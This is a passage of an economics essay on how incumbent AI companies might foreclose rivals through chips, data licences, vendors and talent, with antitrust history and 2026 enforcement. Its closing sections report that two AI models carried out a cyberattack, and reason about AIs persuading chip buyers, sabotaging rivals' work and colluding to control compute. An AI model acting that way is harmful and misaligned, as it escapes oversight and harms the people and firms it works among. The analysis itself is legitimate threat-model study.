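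Nvidia owns shares in several AI developers and could supply them first. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, warns that Nvidia has an incentive to do this but says there is no public evidence that it has done so. She also says the inquiry found that Microsoft and Amazon had in effect tied their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic to spending on their own clouds. This made it harder for smaller cloud companies to win those developers as customers, but gave the developers computing power.

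SpaceX competes with Anthropic but rents chips to it, under a spring 2026 deal that could earn SpaceX up to $45 billion over several years. If SpaceX had refused, it would have had to find another customer or forgo the money. Meta, after an internal debate, declined to rent chips to Anthropic, at least for now. It may have wanted the chips for itself, and outsiders can't tell whether it also wanted to keep them from Anthropic.

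### Paid licences and blocked crawlers

Data licences are far cheaper. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products.

These sums buy non-exclusive access. Reddit signed a similar agreement with OpenAI three months after its agreement with Google. If five developers were each willing to pay Reddit $60 million a year, an exclusive licence to that one website's data would have to cost at least $300 million a year to make up for the lost sales.

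Websites can block crawlers for free, and many have done so without any encouragement from an incumbent. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) traced the rules that about 14,000 websites set for crawlers. Within a year, sites had completely closed to AI crawlers about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

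Blocking crawlers harms newcomers most, because established developers already have copies of the older pages. An incumbent benefits without spending anything. But the usual signal, a file called robots.txt, is only a request that crawlers can ignore. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Even if Reddit wins, Anthropic will have had the text in the meantime.

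Search came closest to exclusivity. In July 2024, 404 Media found that Google was the only major search engine that could still show new Reddit posts. Reddit denied that this was connected to its Google licence and said it had been unable to agree terms with other search companies. Users notice when a search engine loses a popular site, and no other site can replace it, whereas a language model needs only enough good conversation, whatever the source.

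### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of human feedback, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta probably cared more about hiring Wang than about cutting off its competitors' supply. But those competitors had to decide whether to keep buying from a company nearly half owned by a rival, and their reaction is the best evidence available on how quickly a data vendor can be replaced.

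Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024 and had meant to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, though it had started to do so months before. Scale never cut anyone off. The customers chose to leave, and their main fear was that Meta would learn their research plans from the tasks they sent.

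Other vendors picked up the work almost immediately. Handshake, which recruits students and graduates, told reporters that demand had tripled overnight. Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new business by year's end. Surge AI already had more revenue than Scale. In mid-July, Scale laid off 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. By late August, TechCrunch reported that Meta's new AI laboratory was also buying from Surge and Mercor, and that some of its researchers thought Scale's data was poor, which Meta disputed.

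The customers seem to have lost very little time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Google released Gemini 3 in November. The switch might have delayed particular projects by a few weeks. If it delayed Google by a month, and exclusion had been Meta's only aim, Meta would have paid $14.3 billion, minus the remaining value of its Scale shares, for that month's delay.

### Pay offers, team hires and non-competes

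Meta also tried to recruit researchers directly that summer. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few leadership roles came with offers of that size, and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much.

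At least two of the recruits had gone back to OpenAI by the end of August, after less than a month at Meta. OpenAI also had to raise pay for the rest of its staff to keep them. The Wall Street Journal later calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An incumbent that bids for outsiders may have to give its existing staff a raise too, so the total cost can be much higher than the offers themselves.

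Buying most of a team at once can do more damage. In 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million in a deal with Inflection and hired most of its 70 or so employees. Whatever Microsoft's reasons were, the deal removed a rival, because what remained of Inflection stopped competing at the frontier and turned to business software. Google paid $2.4 billion in July 2025 to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology, but most of the employees stayed, and another company agreed to buy the business three days later.

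Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) study the general question with far more data in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* They start with a model in which an inventor has an idea that could displace an established company. If she joins a newcomer, the newcomer uses the idea and takes the market. The established company can therefore gain by offering her more money and then not using the idea, much like the monopolist who buys a patent and leaves it unused.

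A study followed the careers of more than 760,000 American inventors. Compared with those who went to a young company, those who went to a large established one earned 12.6% more, and their inventive output fell by 6–11%. The established company therefore paid roughly 20–27% more for each unit of invention.

This fits the model but doesn't prove that companies hire people to keep them idle. Inventors at large companies may have more meetings or work on problems that produce fewer patents. Secrecy could also play a part, since an AI researcher's best work might never be patented or published. Even if deliberate exclusion explained the whole difference, the established companies were still getting most of the normal output from the people they hired, so the money spent on hiring them need not be entirely wasted.

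The cheaper approach is to stop employees from leaving for competitors. A non-compete clause bars them from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave, and the employer may pay their salary during that time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain. A salary of $1 million would be a lot to pay someone not to work, but it is a small fraction of Meta's best offers, and it reliably keeps that person from working for a competitor for twelve months.

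California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce noncompete clauses against ordinary employees. North Dakota and Oklahoma do the same, as does Minnesota for agreements signed since July 2023. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban the clauses almost everywhere in the United States in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Elsewhere, courts often enforce a clause if they consider its length and scope reasonable. But a company can bind only its own employees, so a rival can still recruit from other companies or from universities.

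### Noam Shazeer leaves Google twice

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. He left in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot he had developed, and co-founded Character.AI. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought him back with several of his colleagues. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* cites reporting from the time that his return was a key motive for the deal. He became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

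In 2026 Shazeer wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards, he left for OpenAI. He left less than two years after the deal, as The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* reports. At OpenAI he leads research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

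Shazeer hasn't publicly said that he left because of the cut, and he may have had other reasons. But former employees also say that researchers at Google have to fight internally for computing power, even though Google owns more of it than anyone else. If even Google can't give its most expensive researcher all the chips he wants, another company can attract him by offering some. Compute and talent are therefore hard to separate, since an incumbent needs chips to keep its researchers.

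Shazeer stayed at Google for less than 24 months, so the $2.7 billion deal cost more than $110 million a month. Besides keeping him from competitors, Google got his work on Gemini, his colleagues and a licence to Character.AI's technology. The deal also affected competition beyond his stay, since Character.AI announced at the time that it would rely more on other companies' models. But it kept him from OpenAI for less than two years, and he arrived there knowing a great deal about how Google had built Gemini.

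### A thousand researchers or a fifth of new chips

How the cost of talent compares with the cost of chips depends on how much a company must pay to outbid everyone else. At $100 million per researcher over four years, using the figure Altman alleged, a thousand researchers would cost $25 billion a year. At Deitke's rate they would cost $62.5 billion. At OpenAI's average stock award they would cost $1.5 billion, but a company would have to offer more than that to outbid OpenAI.

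Nvidia reported about $194 billion in data-center sales, which include chips and networking equipment, for the financial year that ended in January 2026. Buying 30% of that would have cost $58 billion. An incumbent that would have bought 10% anyway would have spent an extra $39 billion, so tying up the researchers looks $14 billion cheaper.

The cost per month of delay is what matters, though. Suppose that 5,000 people in the world are good enough, as in the earlier illustration, and that 1,000 of them move to the incumbent. Suppose also that other buyers cut their purchases of chips or labour by 1% for each 1% rise in price. The rival has a fixed monthly budget, spends 80% of it on computing power and 20% on researchers, and can't replace one with the other. It had expected to finish in a year.

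| | Extra 20% of new chips | 1,000 of 5,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly bill | $39 billion | $25 billion |
| Price increase for everyone else | 29% | 25% |
| Increase in the rival's total cost | 23% | 5% |
| Delay | 2.7 months | 0.6 months |
| Bill per month of delay | $14 billion | $42 billion |

The researchers cost less in total but three times as much per month of delay, mainly because they take up a much smaller part of the rival's budget. The costs per month of delay would be equal at about $8.5 million a year per researcher. Below that price, an incumbent would do better to buy talent, not counting what it gets back.

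The incumbent can recover part of what it spends on either chips or researchers. If it gets 95% of the value back by running its own models on the extra chips, their net cost falls to about $700 million per month of delay. To match that, the researchers would have to produce work worth more than 98% of their pay. That would be hard for people who cost $25 million a year each, particularly if the incumbent has too few chips for them to work with. But an incumbent with no use for the chips would lose far more than 5% of their value.

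The result also depends heavily on how many capable researchers there are, which nobody knows. If there are only 2,000, hiring half of them doubles the pay of the rest, and the rival's project takes 2.4 months longer. Each month of delay then costs the incumbent about $10 billion, less than the gross figure for chips. A rival that needs particular people and can't hire them at any price might be delayed much longer.

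An incumbent keeps the chips it buys, though they lose value, whereas its researchers can resign and new ones finish their training every year. But buying a fixed share of new chips is getting more expensive. Nishball and colleagues expect spending on AI hardware and data centers to be well over $2 trillion in 2028, and 20% of that would be more than $400 billion. An incumbent would have to keep spending on that scale, because last year's purchases don't stop a rival from buying this year's chips.

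### American Can's machine contracts

In an older case, from the American tin-can industry, exclusion was plainly the aim. More than 100 independent firms made cans in the late 1890s. The founders of American Can, set up in 1901, bought about 90% of the country's can-making plants, often at extravagant prices, and closed two-thirds of them, according to LexPlug, which publishes summaries of court cases. Most sellers had to promise not to make cans within 3,000 miles of Chicago for 15 years. American Can also signed exclusive contracts with the leading makers of can-making machines, so that newcomers couldn't equip a factory. It therefore tied up the people who knew the business and the equipment, as well as the plants.

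Judge Rose (1916), in *United States v. American Can Co*, found that because of the company's contracts with the machine makers, competitors could hardly get modern automatic machinery for the first year or two. They still had some difficulty until the contracts ran out after six years. But can-making machinery was cheap to install compared with equipment in other industries, and American Can's high prices gave newcomers a good reason to enter the business. They could begin with older or simpler machines and improve them later.

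American Can had bought nearly the whole industry but still lost Edwin Norton, one of the men who knew the business best, to a new competitor. Norton had helped to organise American Can and became one of its executives, as Fortune recounts. In 1904, three years before the machine contracts expired, he helped to found Continental Can, which by 1954 was earning almost $21 million a year after tax.

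Judge Rose concluded that American Can's founders had designed it as a monopoly, but he declined to break it up because he thought that too drastic a remedy. The company remained large for decades. According to *United States v. American Can Co.* (N.D. Cal. 1949), it agreed in 1924 to stop tying other purchases to the lease of its can-closing machines. The government was back in court over the company's contracts 25 years later.

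Continental was in business within three years, but a maker of AI chips couldn't start with an older machine so easily. It would need years to replace TSMC's factories and probably decades to replace ASML's lithography equipment, so exclusive contracts for such equipment could last much longer than American Can's did. The pledges American Can got from former owners are a closer parallel to tying up AI talent, though their terms of 15 years and 3,000 miles were far stricter than anything a researcher in California could be held to today.

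## How the answer depends on who the incumbent is

American Can could get exclusive contracts from the makers of can-making machines because it had bought most of the plants that used them. No AI developer has bought out its industry in this way. The companies that make a developer's chips and rent it computing power also serve its competitors, and in a shortage they can easily replace it as a customer.

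Slawson considers a developer that buys so much computing power that it can order its suppliers to serve nobody else. He doesn't regard this as a significant risk yet, because most developers buy too little to make such a demand and the technology giants have their own computing power. He was describing the market of 2023 and 2024, and the leading developers have since become much larger customers. But the shortage of computing power has weakened any threat to buy elsewhere, so a developer that wants exclusivity has to pay for it.

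A developer can withhold its own user logs or access to its model without anyone's agreement. It can also outbid most newcomers for researchers, though it can't make them stay.

### Refusing to sell and buying exclusively

In the United States, a company can usually choose its customers. The main exception comes from a dispute between ski resorts. Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It then withdrew from the arrangement, refused to sell its lift tickets to Highlands, which wanted to put together its own pass, and rejected vouchers that it could have exchanged for their full value in cash. The Supreme Court upheld Highlands' victory because a jury could conclude that the company had given up short-term sales to weaken a smaller competitor.

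Later courts have kept this exception narrow. Under the test from the Facebook case, a company that has never dealt with a rival can lawfully keep refusing to do so. A newcomer therefore has the weakest claim, and a developer that never sells access to its best model is legally safer than one that sells access and then withdraws it.

In an exclusive dealing contract, a supplier or distributor agrees to work with only one company. Even a monopolist may legally sign one unless the contract closes off a substantial share of the market. Slawson gives the recent example of Google, which paid Apple $18 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. A court ruled in 2024 that Google's agreements with Apple and other browser providers were illegal. Search engines improve with use, and the agreements kept competitors from getting enough searches to improve. A court might reason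 similarly about an incumbent that paid all three makers of high-bandwidth memory not to supply its rivals.

The government had sued Google in 2020, so the ruling took about four years. An incumbent that wants to delay a rival by one year could do so long before a court ruled. If it sees a one-in-three chance of paying $3 billion in damages, the legal risk adds $1 billion to its expected costs but doesn't shorten the delay.

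### Whether regulators should act early

Slawson wants Congress to change the law before anyone dominates AI. A newcomer could sue over a refusal to deal even if it had never been a customer. It would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that predation was one motive for the refusal, whereas courts now ask whether predation was the only conceivable motive. Developers would have to disclose their test results and how much compute they used. Slawson also wants regulators to treat a compute supplier's minority stake in an AI developer much like a merger.

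Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it, which is a reason to act quickly. They say that action against the big technology companies came too late, or ended in fines too small to restore competition. They point out that Meta's shares rose by more than 20% the day after senators berated its chief executive in early 2024. But Meta had just reported strong earnings and announced its first dividend, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about regulation.

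Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues against early intervention in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*. His main evidence is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, which did not stay exclusive. Microsoft committed about $13 billion, beginning in 2019, and became OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it gave up that exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new cloud contracts, and in October it gave up that right too. OpenAI meanwhile signed cloud deals with CoreWeave and Google. It had also agreed in 2024 to supply its chatbot to Apple.

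Jonathan Barnett argues that such partnerships help newcomers, because few other investors would have paid for OpenAI's computing power so early. If regulators discouraged them, the technology giants might be the only companies able to develop frontier models. He also counts 648 firms in which 13 large technology companies invested between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly without gaining control. He counts a firm once for each investor, so the developer AI21 appears five times. His figures for Microsoft are also inconsistent, with 96 firms in the text and 25 in a table. His general point still holds, because most of the investments he lists are in applications and tools, where one company would struggle to dominate.

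The Microsoft case is good evidence that a supplier can't easily hold on to a developer that has grown large and has other offers, but weaker evidence about a newcomer without other offers. OpenAI also took more than five years from Microsoft's first investment to get out of the exclusive arrangement. Jonathan Barnett's facts stop at the end of 2025, before the worst of the memory shortage.

Jonathan Barnett disagrees with Slawson partly about what antitrust law is for. Barnett wants proof of harm to consumers and would protect only competitors at least as efficient as the incumbent. Under that standard, a small laboratory with an inferior model might get no help, even if more chips would have made it a serious rival. So Barnett could be wrong that the risk of foreclosure is low even if he is right that regulators should hold back. If regulators do hold back, an incumbent also faces less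 legal risk.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The most relevant investigation concerns Nvidia. According to NDTV, which carried a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the Justice Department has asked whether the company pressured customers. Officials have also explored whether it unfairly allocated more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Groq is a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025. The investigation began under President Biden. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* relays a November Semafor report that also described an antitrust investigation but did not state its scope. Neither report describes a finding of wrongdoing.

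The Federal Trade Commission's most prominent AI inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, including harm from AI systems that escape control, rather than the foreclosure of inputs. It began in 2026 and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from the commission's 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and developers, on which the FTC (2025) published a staff report. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes the commission under its current chairman as less aggressive towards business, though it has continued cases against Meta and Amazon.

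Legal 500's *Semiconductor Antitrust* (2026) describes a reported commission investigation into whether a leading semiconductor company is refusing to license its designs to rivals or licensing them worse ones, which would be a clear case of input foreclosure. It also covers a class action accusing the major memory makers of jointly cutting ordinary memory production and moving capacity to high-bandwidth memory to raise prices. The companies dispute this, and the case is at an early stage. If the accusation is true, the scheme hurt buyers of phones and PCs but gave AI developers more of the memory they need.

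Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed in October 2026 to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The status could let the regulator intervene in how Microsoft bundles its AI assistant, Copilot, with other products. A final decision is due by February. The regulator hasn't opened a formal investigation of cloud computing under these powers, but it wants Amazon and Microsoft to make switching easier.

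### A supplier that could close its own bottleneck

A chip or cloud company with its own AI can refuse to supply a rival without having to persuade another company to do so, but it loses the sale. In Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti*, the researcher David Widder describes the companies in this supply chain as allies in some ways and competitors in others. They all want people to use more AI, but Nvidia wants to remain the dominant chip designer, while Google makes its own chips to depend less on Nvidia.

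Another argument, which Jonathan Barnett takes from the Chicago school, is that a supplier has little to gain from foreclosure. Suppose an AI service sells for 100 and costs 30 to provide, not counting chips. A supplier with a monopoly on chips can charge the developer up to 70 for them and take the whole profit. If it shuts the developer out and runs the service itself at the same cost, it still earns 70.

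The argument fails if the customer might one day threaten the supplier's monopoly. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software for Netscape's web browser instead of Windows, and that customers would then no longer need Windows. Microsoft therefore gave away its own browser and restricted how computer makers could distribute Netscape's. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that designs its own chips. Nvidia has the most reason to hold back such a customer, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all design chips and together have about two thirds of the cloud market, so Nvidia could hardly do without their business.

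Rewarding loyal customers costs an incumbent less than refusing to sell to the others. If Nvidia gave larger allocations to companies that bought its other products, as the Justice Department suspects, it was using the chip shortage to sell more. A rival that bought networking equipment elsewhere could still have waited longer for chips.

### A state and the edge of its authority

A state can forbid a sale instead of paying suppliers to cooperate. The supplier bears the loss, and the government pays mainly for enforcement, but the supplier then has a reason to fight the ban. EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces board probe amid scrutiny of China chip sales lobbying* (2026) reports that Nvidia secured changes allowing some chips to reach China. Citing Bloomberg Television, it also reports that the company faces an independent board investigation amid scrutiny of its lobbying.

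The US government can give Nvidia orders directly, but ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. To direct these companies, it needs their governments to cooperate or has to threaten to cut the companies off from American technology or customers.

Even an American company's products are hard to control once they leave the country. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with sending about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says it was a victim. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the shipments would be 50,000 chips. The co-founder's trial will not begin until March 2027, and if the charges are true, the recipients will have had the servers for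 at least a year by then.

A state has less power over researchers. It can refuse a foreign researcher a visa, but she may then go to work for the rival. Stopping its own citizens from leaving would be more effective, but few democracies would accept the political consequences.

Slawson's last resort against private monopolies would give a government much more control over compute. He suggests a national company that would design and make chips and could sell them strategically to keep the cloud market competitive. A government could use the same company to foreclose a rival, and there would be no private shareholders lobbying to sell the rival chips.

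### AI systems that still need human factories

No AI system is known to have tried to keep chips from a human competitor. The closest evidence is that some systems have acted outside their owners' control. According to Keith, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face. This makes independent action by AI systems less hypothetical, but it doesn't show that they could or would direct the world's chip supply. That claim rests on argument, and the first difficulty with it is that people run the factories.

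AI Impacts, a research group, argues in an essay that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because AI depends on people. Data centers need electricity from a grid that people maintain. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes skills that engineers learn on the job and often never write down. An AI with long-term goals would have to practise all this work before it could safely do without people, and people would be more likely to notice it running a chip factory than deceiving them.

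The essay is about killing people, but an AI's dependence on new chips also affects foreclosure. If chips last six years and the AI's stock is evenly spread in age, it loses half of them within three years of its supply stopping. Most AI chips now in use are fairly new, so the losses would come later. The AI would still need to keep the chip factories running while denying their output to its rivals.

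An AI may find it easier to influence who gets chips than to run the factories itself, since it wouldn't need to know how to make them. It might control a company's purchasing budget, or persuade the few executives who allocate scarce chips. AI Impacts considers it much harder to win over everyone with the relevant skills than a small, selected group, and a small group may be enough here. A reader of the essay also complained that it missed partial solutions because it didn't try to solve these problems from the AI's point of view. Influencing a few buyers and sellers could be one such solution.

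But influence of this kind works only while people go along with it. If they realised what was happening, they could sell to someone else or stop production. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how such a refusal could give people bargaining power even over an AI that they can't punish. The AI can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, so people produce only what they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance. In this model, the AI pays if

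*β* ≥ *I* / *E*

where *E* is what it gains from trade, *I* is what it gains from ignoring people, and *β* is how much it values goods delivered later compared with goods today. If trade is worth 8 and ignoring people is worth 5, the AI pays as long as it values later delivery at 62.5% or more of immediate delivery.

Thompson's model treats humanity as a single producer. If there were several chip factories, one could keep selling to the AI while the others refused, and it would earn more because of their refusal. The premise that AI systems could direct chip supply is therefore plausible if they can pay or persuade the right people, but much less plausible if they have to overcome organised resistance.

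AI systems could withhold their own work more easily. If a rival relied on them to write code or grade training data, they could harm it by doing the job badly, without a factory's cooperation. The rival could avoid this by using a different model, unless that model was also working against it.

### Five incumbents and one bill

So far there has been only one incumbent. Suppose instead that there are five, that each would gain 10 from keeping a rival out, and that doing so costs 30. None would pay the whole cost alone, because it would lose 20. Together they would gain 50 and come out 20 ahead, but each would rather let the others pay:

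| Incumbents that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | −20 | 10 |

If four are sure to pay, the fifth does better by staying out and gaining 10 than by joining and gaining 4. The four could still succeed without it. If any of them left, the other three would only break even and might give up, so each has a reason to stay. But the five would have trouble deciding which of them stays out, and the rival may enter while they argue.

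They could solve this with a contract that takes effect only once four of them have signed. AI companies would struggle to use one, because an agreement among competitors to shut out another is likely to be illegal and no court would enforce it. Legal 500 explains that companies may cut supply at the same time if each decides to independently, but not by agreement. States have more freedom, since allied governments can coordinate export controls openly. AI systems acting outside the law could not turn to a court, though they might find other ways to make binding promises. Both that possibility and the assumption that their interests would be similar enough for a bargain are speculative.

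### The incumbent that supplies the rival

Even if the incumbents agree on who pays, one of them can profit by selling to the rival. Suppose one incumbent would make 12, after all costs, by selling the rival computing power. It would lose the 10 it gains from exclusion, leaving it 2 better off. The other four would lose 40 between them, so they could afford to outbid the rival, but they would then have to share that cost as well.

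This reverses the usual reason for expecting an incumbent to outbid a newcomer. A single incumbent that gained the whole 50 from exclusion would turn down any offer below that. With five incumbents sharing that gain equally, the rival needs to offer any one of them only a little over 10. It may need even less if they distrust each other, because an incumbent that expects another to sell has no benefit from exclusion left to protect and might as well sell first.

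The premise that no incumbent would supply a rival looks weak for companies, because a rival needs only one willing supplier. Meta declined to rent chips to Anthropic, but SpaceX agreed to, and Google supplies OpenAI.

For AI systems, Thompson describes a similar temptation. In one version of the model, several equally strong superintelligences each control an area, and people can move part of their production from one to another. An AI that takes everything from the people in its area gets a large amount once and much less after they leave. One that takes a moderate amount keeps them. It chooses restraint if

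*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything, *T* is what it gets each period by taking less, *s* is what it gets each period after people leave, and *δ* is how much it values income one period later compared with income now. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI shows restraint when *δ* is at least one half.

An AI that denied people compute could lose them in the same way. Chipmakers and engineers might move to a competing AI's area if it let them keep some of the chips they made, and that AI would gain their output. Thompson assumes that the competing AI would treat them better, and doesn't derive this from the model. If the AI systems colluded, people would have no better area to move to, and nobody would supply the human rival either.

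Thompson's model covers what an AI takes from people but leaves out what they might build. An AI that welcomed chipmakers who had left another AI would want their output, but it might fear a human-built competitor as much as the other AI did. It could offer them chips for medicine, entertainment and running their factories while forbidding them to train a frontier model. To enforce that ban, it would have to monitor how they used every large group of chips. If it traded chips for their output without enforcing the ban, it would be in the same position as the incumbent that gains 12 from the sale and loses 10 from the competition.
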